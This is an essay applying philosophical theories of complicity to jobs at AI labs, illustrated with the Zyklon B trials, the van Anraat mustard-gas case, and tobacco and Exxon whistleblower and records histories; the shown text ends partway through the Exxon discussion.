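# How complicity differs between jobs at AI labs: infrastructure, evaluation, product, sales and policy

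## What complicity is and how it is graded

A person is complicit when they contribute to a wrong that someone else commits and know, or are in a position to know, that they are contributing. The other person's act, such as a robbery or a fraud, is called the principal wrong. Lawyers use the idea for accomplices to crimes. Philosophers have extended it to people who never meant any harm, such as shoppers who buy clothes from sweatshops and doctors who treat prisoners between sessions of torture. Critics of the companies that build the most capable AI systems apply it to the people who work there. If such a company does something seriously wrong, are the engineer who keeps its computers running, the tester, the salesperson and the lobbyist all to blame, and equally so?

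A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab makes a model in a training run, which is weeks or months of computation on data, and then sells access to the model. Infrastructure engineers look after the training cluster, which is many thousands of linked chips. They schedule the work, find failing hardware and restart the run when it crashes. Evaluators test what a model can do or tends to do, often before its release, for instance whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Some are employees and others work for outside organisations. Product staff turn the model into something people use, such as a chat app, and decide how it behaves there. Sales staff sign up companies and government departments as customers. Policy staff follow bills, write the company's comments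 on them and meet legislators, and labs also hire outside lobbyists for some of this work. Few of these people decide what the company does, so critics tend to accuse them of complicity and accuse the executives more directly.

### Contributing to a wrong and committing it

The most developed scheme for grading such accusations comes from Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Lepora is a doctor who worked for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin is a political philosopher. For any alleged case, they ask whether the act counts as complicity, whether the person could and should have known what it contributed to, how much blame it deserves, and whether it was still the right thing to do given the alternatives.

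The first question is whether someone contributed to a wrong or committed it with others. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each is responsible for all of it, much as each partner in a business partnership is liable for all of the firm's debts. A contributor helps without being one of them. *On Complicity and Compromise* gives the example of a householder who gives a Boy Scout money for his troop's project, which contributes to the project without making the householder a Scout.

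The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* that ordinary consumers are not joint wrongdoers with the companies they buy from, because they share no plan with them. They fit none of the forms of joint wrongdoing that Lepora and Goodin's book distinguishes: identical action, conspiracy, cooperation, and collusion, which is cooperation in secret. Employees are a harder case because they do share plans with their employer. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, uses two examples from technology to distinguish contributors from co-principals. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to whatever harm others later do with it. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals, because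 their work is part of the tracking. By the same reasoning, a lab employee could be a contributor to one wrong and a co-principal in another.

Ignoring a wrong, forgiving it or keeping company with the wrongdoer may be shabby, but it is complicity only if it contributes to wrongdoing. For example, a neighbour's silence about a burglary contributes if the burglars strike again because they know the neighbour will never report them.

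### The criteria

Contributions differ in several ways, and people who argue about complicity often have different ones in mind.

Essentiality is whether the wrong could have happened without the contribution. If a neighbour gives a burglar the spare key to a house that nobody can enter without one, the key is essential. If a back window is also open, the key is only what Lepora and Goodin call potentially essential, meaning that some ways of carrying out the burglary need it and others don't.

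Centrality, how large a part the contribution plays, turns this into a matter of degree. Lepora and Goodin list the ways in which the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and ask what share of the total depends on the contribution:

centrality = probability of the ways that need the contribution ÷ probability of all the ways

Suppose an office worker is set on reading a colleague's private email. There is a 60% chance they will use a password borrowed from you, a 30% chance they will use an unlocked screen, and a 10% chance they will guess the password, so your help has a centrality of 0.6. If borrowing from you were the only way, the centrality would be 1, so essentiality is the highest degree of centrality. Complicity also depends on the size of the contribution. *The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011) says that an arms dealer who sells terrorists more weapons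 is more complicit in what they do with them.

This way of measuring gives an answer to overdetermination, a situation in which people make more contributions than the outcome needs, so that no single one is necessary. Four marksmen in a firing squad hit the same heart at the same moment. Any one of them can truthfully point out that the prisoner would have died without his bullet. But the other three guns might have jammed, and in that case his shot would have decided the matter, so it was potentially essential when he fired it. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, pushes the numbers up. Ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at one man, and ten rocks would have been enough to kill him. Katz holds that every thrower contributed to the death. For a shopper who is customer number one million and one of a large retailer, though, Katz concedes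 that the contribution is tiny, and that calling it complicity does not by itself show that the purchase is wrong on balance. That concession matters for any company with thousands of staff. It is easy to show that an employee contributed something and much harder to show that the something was large. (The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz would hold people accountable for intentionally taking part even where their act changes nothing.)

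A related idea is replaceability. A person is replaceable if someone else would do the same work in their place, like a shopkeeper who sells a rifle to a killer in a town full of gun shops. On the measure above, this lowers the sale's centrality, because the killer could have bought a rifle at many other shops, but not to zero.

Proximity means how few later choices by other people lie between a contribution and the harm, not physical distance. A barman who gives a drunk customer back his car keys is closer to the crash than the brewery that supplied the beer, because the publican, the barman and the drinker all make choices after the brewery does. Lepora and Goodin also count chance events. Each choice or chance event makes it less certain that the contribution will end in the wrong, and they hold that responsibility shrinks accordingly.

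Reversibility is whether a contributor can later withdraw the contribution or undo its effect. When you learn what your friend wants your ladder for, you can ask for it back, but you can't make him forget the alarm code. An irreversible act may weigh heavily even early in the chain, because it can lock in the steps that follow.

Lepora and Goodin add three finer points, about timing, a person's part in the planning, and responsiveness. A manager who laughs off a bully's remark on Monday cannot have caused it, but may well help to cause Tuesday's. Of two scientists working on a nuclear bomb, one may have helped to conceive the project while the other does a technical job for pay to someone else's specification; both are complicit, but in very different roles. An assistant who merely accepts a boss's scheme to cheat customers does only what the instructions require, even if she sees that the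 scheme is about to fail, while an assistant who has adopted the scheme as her own will notice the failing step and fix it.

Complicity also depends on shared intent, which is how far the contributor has the same aim as the person or company that commits the wrong. Lepora and Millum adapt an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George takes a job at a chemical weapons factory as a last resort to pay his bills. Henry takes the same job because he wants chemical warfare to become more effective. The two do identical work, but most people think worse of Henry. Aims can overlap in part, so shared intent also comes in degrees. The 2011 article counted a man who joins a neo-Nazi party as complicit in its violence even if he does nothing to help, because membership signals that he shares its goals. In the 2013 book, a shared aim makes complicity worse but cannot create it without at least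 a potential contribution.

All of these judgements depend on what a person could have expected at the time. Lepora and Goodin's reason is that morality is there to guide action, and nobody can act on information that arrives afterwards. A back-up assassin who never has to fire is still complicit in the killing, because her colleague's gun might have jammed. For the same reason, an act that led to disaster by a route nobody could have foreseen does not count against the person who did it. People are responsible for what they could and should have found out, so ignorance is no defence if a little effort would have corrected it. But Lepora and Goodin do not think people should have known what they could not possibly have known.

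### The formula and a bank robbery

Lepora and Goodin hold that blame for complicity depends on four things: how bad the principal wrong is, how far the contributor is responsible for contributing, how much the contribution amounts to, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Written out, as in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, the formula is:

blameworthiness = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

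Responsibility depends on three conditions: the person acted voluntarily, knew or should have known that the act contributed, and knew or should have known that what it contributed to was wrong. If any condition is completely unmet, the person bears no responsibility. "Contribution" covers centrality, proximity, reversibility, and details of timing and planning. "Shared purpose" is the book's term for shared intent.

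Imagine that two armed people rob a bank with help from four others. The planner designed the raid for a share of the money but backed out of going along on the day. The driver, an outsider, knew about the robbery and was promised a bonus if it succeeded. The informant, a cleaner at the bank, sold the guards' hours to a stranger for a flat fee without asking why he wanted them, though she should have guessed. The teller opened the vault at gunpoint. Let the badness of the robbery be 10, with responsibility and contribution each scored from 0 to 1 and shared purpose from 0 to 5. Every figure in this example is invented.

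| Person | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 0.9 | 5 | (1 × 10 × 0.9) + (1 × 5) = 14 |
| Driver | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | (1 × 10 × 0.5) + (1 × 2) = 7 |
| Informant | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | (0.8 × 10 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0) = 4.8 |
| Teller | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | (0 × 10 × 0.9) + (0 × 0) = 0 |

The formula applies to a getaway driver only if the driver is outside the gang, because it covers only people who contribute to a wrong without committing it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* treats a driver who belongs to the gang as a co-principal. The planner is both a co-principal in the conspiracy and a contributor to the robbery.

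Some of these results do not depend on the exact numbers. The teller scores zero however much the robbers needed him, because responsibility multiplies everything else. The informant scores above zero even without caring whether the robbery succeeds. But the order of the driver and the informant rests on a guess about the informant's contribution. If the robbers could hardly have got in without the guards' hours, that contribution might be 0.9, which would raise the informant's score to 7.2, just above the driver's. The figures also do not show that the planner is twice as guilty as the driver. If the scale for shared purpose ran to 50 instead of 5, the driver's score would jump to 25 while the informant's stayed at 4.8, though nothing about either of them had changed. Oddly, the formula also leaves badness out of its second half, so sharing a shoplifter's aim adds as much blame as sharing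 a murderer's, unless the scale accounts for the gravity of the aim. Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as a heuristic for decisions, and it is most useful for finding out which factor two people disagree about.

Coercion also comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* mentions an engineer whose employer threatens to dismiss her unless she helps to build an oppressive system. She is under pressure, but has more choice than the teller held at gunpoint. Lepora and Millum, writing about doctors, accept that a credible threat to someone's life can excuse complicity, but they give no weight to profit or promotion and expect people to take moderate risks rather than help with a wrong. It would be hard to argue that pressure alone brings responsibility close to zero for well-paid engineers who could find other work, though it is less clear what they knew.

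### Blame without a shared aim, and complicity that is right

Many people who defend their work say that they never wanted the harm. Lepora and Goodin answer with a story about a doctor. A wife wants sleeping drugs to give secretly to her husband while she sees her lover, and a doctor who knows this prescribes them for a huge sum. The doctor has no interest in the affair. He would be delighted if she lost the prescription on the way home and had to pay for another. He is complicit in wronging the husband all the same, because he did something he knew would help. What he intended was to write the prescription, and that is intention enough. (Whether criminal law should ask for knowledge or for purpose was an open question even for the drafters of the American Model Penal Code.)

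So the threshold is low, as Lepora and Goodin intend. Crossing it means only that a person has "a case to answer", and the answer may be a good one. They treat complicity as wrong *pro tanto*, which means it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Oskar Schindler supplied the German war effort from his factories and kept on good terms with SS officers, and by doing so saved more than 1,200 Jewish workers from deportation and death. Lepora and Millum think he was complicit and would have been mistaken to refuse.

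The book's longest example is the aid effort after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when aid organisations fed and treated refugees in camps that the killers controlled. The militias siphoned off supplies and used the refugees as a human shield. Lepora and Goodin judge the agencies complicit in that abuse, since they knew or should have known where some of the aid would go, but to different degrees. Setting up the camps without separating fighters from civilians was essential to everything that followed, and almost impossible to reverse once people had settled. Supplying food and water during the cholera epidemic was at most potentially essential, and they think it was right to help at the height of the epidemic. At other times, they argue, an agency should stay out if the harm it contributes to would exceed the good it does. They insist on recognising both that helping can be right and that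 it can still make an agency complicit. An aid worker who claims to have done nothing wrong because their intentions were pure overlooks the harm to other people.

### Critics and a rival account

A reviewer in *Ethics & International Affairs* found the book's framework a little clunky but of real practical help, and warned that some readers would think it too quick to let good consequences excuse complicity. In a later symposium in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Philippe Calain's *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* (2017) described leaving shared intention out of the definition as perhaps controversial but convincing.

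The more searching criticism concerned the book's other long case, in which torturers want a doctor to treat their victim. The book advises her to follow the patient's wishes, even if treating him makes her complicit. Henry Shue, in *Complicity and torture* (2016), accepts the general thesis that contributing to a wrong can be right if one does not share its purpose and can reasonably expect to reduce the victims' suffering. But he doubts that torture as the CIA practised it leaves room for this. Its methods aimed to break prisoners down psychologically into compliance, so a doctor could not assume that the wishes a prisoner expressed were really the prisoner's own. Interrogators who wanted a prisoner disoriented would not let him build a stable relationship with any one doctor. Their control was also so complete that a doctor could do only what the torture regime required.

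Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise: a reply* (2016) grants that such a prisoner might fail the usual tests of capacity to decide, but argues that refusing his request for treatment on that ground would abandon him with no support. Worse, it might reinforce the torturers' message that he is a helpless infant, in which case refusing would itself be complicity. This is a fair answer to the worry about consent, but a weaker one to the point about control, which applies well beyond torture. Anyone who justifies staying inside a harmful organisation by the harm they can prevent there needs enough freedom of action to prevent some of it.

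In a rival account, *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016), Gregory Mellema argues that an accomplice must perform some contributing act and is always to blame for that act. Mellema sorts contributions into three kinds. Enabling, the most serious, means doing something without which the harm would not have happened in the particular way it did. Facilitating makes the harm more likely. Condoning, the least serious, does neither.

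The two accounts differ on the rifle dealer. For Mellema, a dealer who sells the assassin his rifle has enabled the killing, even in a town full of gun shops, because it would not have happened in just that way without the sale. For Lepora and Goodin, the sale is not essential, because the assassin could have bought a rifle elsewhere. Mellema considers the killing as it took place, while Lepora and Goodin consider all the ways it might have happened, so a claim that someone "made it possible" can be true under one test and false under the other. Mellema also counts condoning as a grade of complicity, whereas Lepora and Goodin count it only if it could have some effect.

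A review of *Complicity and Moral Accountability* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that the book rules out blameless complicity from the start and so sets aside the most puzzling cases, such as undercover police officers who contribute to wrongs to prevent worse ones. The objection seems right, and it favours using Lepora and Goodin's scheme to judge AI labs, where many employees say they joined to make a dangerous technology safer. We can't use a theory that settles their case by definition to assess whether they are correct.

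### Naming the wrong

On either account, an accusation of complicity must name a principal wrong, because who contributed and how much blame they bear both depend on it. Lepora and Goodin find the aid agencies in the Rwandan camps complicit in the use of refugees as human shields but not in the genocide, which other people had already committed. They also imagine a scientist who sells the same bomb component to two governments. One uses it for a test in the middle of the ocean, and the other uses it against thousands of civilians. The second sale is worse, although the scientist did the same work for both.

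The charge "complicit in AI" is therefore incomplete until the accuser says what the lab, or one of its customers, did or is likely to do, and why that is wrong. The wrong need not have happened yet, because a contribution is judged by what people could expect of it beforehand. Much of the criticism of frontier labs concerns dangers that may never come about, and philosophers dispute whether imposing a risk is itself a wrong. Lawford-Smith describes a hard-line view, on which no risk of injustice is permissible, however small, and a moderate view, which allows minor risks in pursuit of morally important ends.

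## The Zyklon B trial of 1946: an owner, a manager and a technician

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm Tesch & Stabenow for their part in the same atrocity. The firm sold Zyklon B, a pesticide that was 99% prussic acid. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz and elsewhere. Bruno Tesch owned the firm, Karl Weinbacher was his deputy and Joachim Drosihn was the senior gassing technician. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn. A British hangman executed the two men at Hameln prison on 16 May, according to Executed Today's *1946* (2017).

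### What the prosecution had to prove

Much of the firm's business was lawful. It fumigated ships and barracks, and it taught soldiers and SS men to kill lice with Zyklon B. Other companies made the gas and shipped each order directly to the customer, so the firm contributed to the killings mainly by taking orders.

According to Legal Tools' copy of *The Zyklon B Case*, the official law report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the three men were charged with supplying the gas the SS used to kill citizens of Allied countries in the camps, knowing in advance that this was its purpose. The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the officers on the bench, told them they must be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch & Stabenow had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for.

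Tesch's counsel argued that other firms could have delivered Zyklon B to Auschwitz, and that so many people died there that the SS must have had other sources. The prosecutor replied that Tesch's firm had a monopoly in the region. Tesch's own sworn statement, in The National Archives' *Bruno Tesch*, supports the prosecutor. He said the firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the river Elbe.

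Counsel also argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime unless the supplier necessarily intended it for killing. That argument would clear almost anyone who sells a useful product. The court still convicted, so it must have thought that other customers' innocent uses do not excuse a seller who knows what one customer is doing.

### Who knew

Three former employees gave evidence that Tesch knew. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, said he found a report in the autumn of 1942 that Tesch had dictated after a business trip. In Sehm's account, the report described a meeting at which army leaders complained that burying the Jews they had shot was becoming unhygienic, and proposed killing them with prussic acid instead. Tesch recommended gassing people in a closed space, as was done with vermin, and undertook to train SS men to do it. Sehm said he made a note of this and burnt it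 the next day on a friend's advice. Erna Biagini, a stenographer, remembered a report stating that the gas could kill people as well as vermin, but nothing about a meeting with the army. Another stenographer, Anna Uenzelmann, said Tesch told her about the gassings in about June 1942 and seemed as shocked as she was.

Tesch denied all of it. His counsel reasonably asked why such a careful man would leave a state secret in a file that anyone in the office could open. The judge advocate thought the real strength of the prosecution's case was Tesch's character, because a man like that must have known every detail of his business. The prosecution said that Auschwitz was the firm's second largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and was taking nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

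The prosecution had no direct evidence against Weinbacher. No witness had heard him mention the gassings, and nothing he wrote referred to them. The case rested on his position as the firm's *Prokurist*, a manager with legal authority to act for it. He ran the firm alone while Tesch travelled, which was up to 200 days a year. The prosecutor argued that nobody could do that job without reading Tesch's reports. Weinbacher said there were too many for him to read them all.

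Weinbacher's counsel had a better point about the orders. Killing people takes much less prussic acid than killing insects, so even mass murder might not have shown in the order figures for a very large camp. The judge advocate also asked whether a man who earned commission on profits would keep watching one of the less profitable parts of the business. The court still convicted Weinbacher. This evidence gives more support to the view that he should have known about the killings than to the view that he did know.

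### The technician's power over the supply

Unlike Weinbacher, who had never been inside a camp, Drosihn had checked delousing chambers at Sachsenhausen and Ravensbrück and had visited Neuengamme. He testified that he had once told Tesch about things he saw there that were contrary to human dignity, but he denied knowing about the gassings or the size of the Auschwitz orders. Tesch and Weinbacher said that Drosihn had no part in running the business. When they were both away, another employee held the power of attorney.

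The judge advocate asked whether there was any evidence that Drosihn could influence or prevent the transfer of gas to Auschwitz, and advised that if he could not, no knowledge of its use could make him guilty. This advice is relevant to comparing jobs, but it was not a finding by the court. Legal Tools records no reasons for the acquittal, so the court may have thought that Drosihn lacked power, knowledge or both.

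The advice can also be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, Drosihn had nothing to do with the orders, so he contributed nothing to the supply, and merely knowing about a wrong is not complicity. Lepora and Goodin would agree. On the broad reading, even a person who did help would be innocent if they could not have stopped the sale. A clerk who typed an order for Auschwitz, knowing its purpose, would be acquitted. Lepora and Goodin would call the clerk complicit, though probably not very blameworthy.

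Weinbacher's counsel came close to raising the clerk's case when he argued that his client was only an employee, like Sehm and Biagini, whom nobody had charged despite what they claimed to have known. But Weinbacher, unlike a stenographer, could turn down an order when Tesch was away.

After the verdict, both lawyers pleaded for lighter sentences. Tesch's counsel said that the SS would have achieved its aims by other means without him, which is an appeal to replaceability. Weinbacher's counsel said that the SS would have handed his client to the Gestapo, the secret police, if he had refused. Both pleas failed, and they were awkward to make because both men had sworn that they knew nothing, and someone who knows nothing has no reason to weigh the consequences of refusing.

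### The directors of IG Farben

IG Farben, the German chemical company, also had a stake in Zyklon B. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried its leaders from August 1947 to June 1948. Prosecutors indicted 24 men, but one was dropped from the trial because of illness. The tribunal convicted 13 of the other 23, sentenced them to between one and a half and eight years in prison, and acquitted the remaining ten on every count (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #6, The IG Farben Case*).

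Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII* lists nine convictions for plundering property in occupied countries and five for slave labour. Only Fritz ter Meer was convicted of both. None of the convictions was for the gas, and the tribunal convicted nobody of planning aggressive war, conspiring to do so, or belonging to the SS.

The gas charge came under the slave labour count and concerned Degesch, a pest control company that supplied Zyklon B to the SS. IG Farben owned 42.5% of Degesch, and three of the accused, Wilhelm Mann, Heinrich Hörlein and Carl Wurster, sat on its eleven-member supervisory board. According to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII*, the judges found that the three had no "persuasive influence" on Degesch's management and no significant knowledge of how customers used its products. The board seldom met, and the reports its members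 received contained little information.

The judges would not infer knowledge of the extermination programme from the large shipments to the camps, because crowded camps with bad sanitation need insecticide. But Degesch's manager, Gerhard Peters, learned of the programme in the summer of 1943 from a man named Gerstein, introduced by a senior SS doctor, who swore him to secrecy on pain of death. Peters testified that he had kept the secret from the directors.

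So large orders counted against Weinbacher in Hamburg but were not enough to convict the directors at Nuremberg. The difference is partly fair, because Weinbacher ran his firm for more than half the year while the directors came to occasional meetings, and witnesses in Hamburg described talk of the gassings inside the office. Even so, the Nuremberg judges might well have acquitted him. The directors were more senior in German industry than any of the Hamburg defendants, yet they had less say over where the gas went. For an AI lab, this suggests asking what a person can decide before asking how senior they are.

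A German court sentenced Peters to five years and acquitted two other Degesch employees, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA) report *Two Germans Charged with Giving Nazis Poison Gas to Exterminate Jews Acquitted*. Peters was later acquitted too. JTA's *Supplier of Cyanide Used in Killing Jews at Auschwitz Acquitted* reported that the final judge saw no "conclusive proof" that the SS had killed anyone with the gas he had delivered. He was acquitted for lack of this proof, even though he had both the knowledge and the power that the Hamburg court looked for.

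### Frans van Anraat and Iraq's mustard gas

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan in the 1980s and sold it to Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. The textile industry uses the chemical, but it is also a main ingredient of mustard gas. Iraq used mustard gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population.

The European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010) reproduces the findings of the Court of Appeal in The Hague. Van Anraat supplied at least 38% of the thiodiglycol that Iraq received from 1980 to 1988. That figure understates his importance, because the other suppliers had stopped by the end of 1984, as international pressure grew, and he went on to deliver at least another 1,116 tons. Iraq depended on him completely from 1985, and the attacks named in the charges took place in 1987 and 1988. The court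 could have cited the other suppliers' withdrawal against any claim that another trader would have filled the orders.

Dutch law required less. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* explains that an accomplice's help only has to have made the crime easier to commit, and need not have been indispensable.

The courts found that by 1986 at the latest van Anraat knew that Iraq was turning his chemical into poison gas and would use the gas in its war, according to NJCM's *Supreme Court of The Netherlands*, a press report of the final ruling. In a later civil case, which he lost to victims of the attacks, van Anraat maintained that he had thought the chemical was for textiles, had dealt with the oil ministry and was not a chemist. The judges in Gerechtshof Den Haag (2015) replied that he had deliberately hidden where the shipments were going.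 An expert had also found no factory in Iraq equipped to make printing ink or textile dye. People who believe that a sale is innocent do not usually disguise it, so van Anraat's concealment is much stronger evidence of knowledge than anything the British had against Weinbacher.

In 2005 the District Court sentenced van Anraat to 15 years for complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide for the same shipments because, according to the International Crimes Database, the prosecution had not proved that he knew of the aim to destroy the Kurdish population. The Court of Appeal raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and the Supreme Court cut it to 16 and a half in 2009 because the proceedings had taken too long. The conviction did not depend on shared intent, and the Court of Appeal assumed that he had acted only for money.

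The Court of Appeal also wanted to warn people who trade in weapons or their raw materials. But most arms dealers have competitors, which makes them harder to convict. Sluiter and Yau point out in *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes* that in a war with many suppliers, it may be impossible to prove whose weapons caused which crime. The philosopher John Gardner holds that help is not complicity if it makes no difference to how much wrong is done. If courts applied that strictly, they might have to acquit every dealer. For mass atrocities, Sluiter and Yau consider holding suppliers liable instead for the risk they knowingly add. The AI industry looks more like the ordinary arms trade than like van Anraat's business, because several labs sell similar models.

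### Problems with the two tests

Later courts have not required an accomplice to have the power to prevent the crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that "a role in a system without influence" is not enough. Yet its appeal judges found that an officer, Jokić, had assisted in a mass execution by coordinating and sending the brigade's equipment, even though he was following his commander's orders. Sluiter and Yau explain that a trial chamber of the International Criminal Court went further, reasoning that the power to frustrate a crime by withdrawing is what distinguishes a principal and that accomplices typically lack it. A subordinate who provides the means can therefore be guilty even if the crime would have happened without them.

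The power test also fails for groups. Suppose a firm has five dispatchers, and a shipment stops only if all five refuse to send it. None of them could have prevented it alone, so the test excuses each of them, although together they could have stopped it. It would be fairer to ask whether each dispatcher told the others what they knew and tried to get them to refuse. Doing that could have been fatal in Germany in 1942, and it is hard to blame Sehm much for burning his note. Employees who can talk to each other safely have less of an excuse. But a group that would have power only if it were organised does not have that power yet, and someone who tries to persuade colleagues and fails has a real defence.

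Criminal courts demand strict proof that a defendant knew of the crime because they can take away a person's liberty or, in 1946, their life. Moral blame also covers what people should have found out. The directors of Degesch may deserve some blame, despite their acquittal, for sitting on a board that learned so little about its own company. A rule that punishes only actual knowledge also gives people a reason not to ask. Dutch law comes a little closer to moral blame, since a person can count as an accomplice if they knowingly accept a reasonable chance that the crime will follow. That standard fits most people at AI labs better, because they are more likely to know of a risk than of a planned crime.

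The comparison with AI still has a serious limit, and it would be absurd to treat a lab's engineers as the moral equals of Tesch. The SS and the Iraqi government intended to kill people, and their suppliers gave them the means. Much of what critics fear from AI labs is accidents or misuse by strangers, which nobody at the lab wants. An employee may never come across anything like the report that Sehm said he found. Also, if the wrong is that a lab recklessly builds something dangerous, the lab is the principal wrongdoer rather than a supplier to one.

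The comparison is closer when a lab sells to a known customer for a known purpose, as in some military contracts. But Tesch's firm had no say in how Zyklon B was used once it had reached a camp. A lab that runs its model on computers it controls may be able to see how a customer is using the model and cut off access, so some of its staff could have more power over its use than Tesch had.

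## Scientists, marketers and lobbyists in tobacco and oil companies

Tesch's gas and van Anraat's chemicals did harm because of what their buyers did with them, whereas cigarettes and petrol do harm in ordinary use. Critics also accuse the companies that sell cigarettes and petrol of misleading the public about that harm. This accusation is useful for comparing jobs because employees can respond to the same danger in different ways. They can measure it, conceal the findings from people who need them, or deny it by telling the public that it does not exist or that nobody knows whether it does. A company can conceal a result without lying, and it can keep denying a danger long after outsiders have proved it.

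### The tobacco ruling of 2006

In 1999 the US government sued the big cigarette companies under a law against racketeering. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. She found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the companies had schemed to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in May 2009 (Harris, 2009, *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs*).

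The defendants were all companies or industry bodies, so Kessler did not have to decide how guilty any employee was, but her findings show how the work was divided. Before the US Surgeon General reported a scientific consensus in 1964 that smoking causes disease, the companies had recognised internally that the evidence against it was growing. Their own scientists had followed that evidence and added to it. From the 1950s the companies campaigned jointly to deny the link in public.

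The Tobacco Institute, the industry's publicity and lobbying body, did much of the denying. Its staff produced press releases, advertisements and brochures, and ran a "College of Tobacco Knowledge" to teach people the industry's case. Marketers had a different role. Kessler found that the companies had marketed cigarettes to children for decades, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. This was wrong in itself, and a marketer could take part in it without making a false claim about cancer.

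In a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, Kessler wrote that lawyers played "an absolutely central role" in the fraud at every stage and directed scientists on what research to do and what to avoid. Lawyers took part in "special projects" at the company-funded Council for Tobacco Research and controlled special accounts that paid for other studies. Steering research to prevent awkward results goes well beyond keeping a client's secrets, which is an ordinary part of a lawyer's job, and it makes the lawyers more central to the concealment than the scientists who worked under them.

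An earlier appeals decision had left Kessler little power to punish the companies or make them pay, according to FindLaw, so she ordered them to publish corrections instead. The companies appealed for years, and the corrections did not run until 2017 and 2018.

### A researcher, an informant and a lobbyist

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble, a psychologist, in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would be easier on the heart. He and a colleague, Paul Mele, showed that rats would press a lever to give themselves nicotine, a standard sign that a drug can be addictive. In 1983 the company made them withdraw a paper on this from a scientific journal, and in 1984 it closed their laboratory. Both men had signed confidentiality agreements, and they told a congressional subcommittee what had happened in April 1994, after the company released them from those agreements. Two weeks earlier,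 the heads of seven tobacco companies had sworn to the same subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

DeNoble measured the danger, tried to publish and failed. It is hard to say that this contributed to the concealment, which other people carried out against his wishes. His ten years of silence afterwards are harder to judge. A lawsuit is a real threat, but a much weaker one than the gun pointed at the bank teller. His silence also mattered less for public health after 1988, when the Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive based on other people's research. But it still protected the company, because only insiders could show that Philip Morris had known.

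Jeffrey Wigand was more senior. He ran research at another cigarette company, Brown & Williamson, from 1989 until it fired him in 1993. In sworn evidence in 1995 and an interview that CBS broadcast in February 1996, he said that the company knew nicotine was addictive and that its lawyers had edited the record of a scientists' meeting. He also said that it had kept using a flavouring in pipe tobacco after he warned that it might cause cancer. Brown & Williamson denied his account, attacked his honesty and sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. It dropped the suit as part of the industry's settlement talks in 1997.

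Wigand took a large salary for four years and spoke out only after he had lost it, which counts against him for those years. His case also shows that concealment can be partly reversed. A person who has helped to hide a fact can usually reveal it later, whereas nobody can reverse a delivery of gas. But revealing the fact doesn't undo the harm that came to smokers in the meantime.

Victor Crawford, a former Maryland state senator, lobbied for the Tobacco Institute in the 1980s. He smoked and developed throat cancer. In 1995 he publicly admitted that he had lied for the industry, said he had done it for the money, and described how lobbyists discredited their critics instead of answering them. He campaigned against smoking until he died in March 1996.

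Crawford had no laboratory and probably knew far less than DeNoble about what the companies had found. This does little to excuse him, because everything he needed to know about cigarettes and cancer had been in the Surgeon General's report since 1964. He was also close to the harm in one respect, since a lobbyist who persuades a few legislators can defeat a bill that week. Other lobbyists would have taken the work, so his role was less central. His repentance can't revive the bills he helped to stop, but a lobbyist who explains the methods makes them easier to resist.

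DeNoble therefore seems the least complicit of the three, but only if the main wrong is the deception. If the main wrong is selling a product that kills its users, his research on nicotine looks less innocent, because the same experiment can support a warning to smokers or help a company design a cigarette that is harder to give up.

### What Exxon's scientists wrote and what the advertisements claimed

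The evidence on oil companies is more systematic. In 2015, journalists published some of Exxon's old memos on global warming. ExxonMobil, formed when the American companies Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, complained of cherry-picking and invited people to read all of the documents. Supran and Oreskes (2017) accepted this invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

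They collected 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials", which were paid advertisements in the *New York Times* laid out like opinion pieces. They classified each document by whether it acknowledged that global warming is real and caused by people, doubted it, did both, or took no position. The percentages below leave out documents that took no position.

| Type of document | Total | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
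|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as reports and speeches | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

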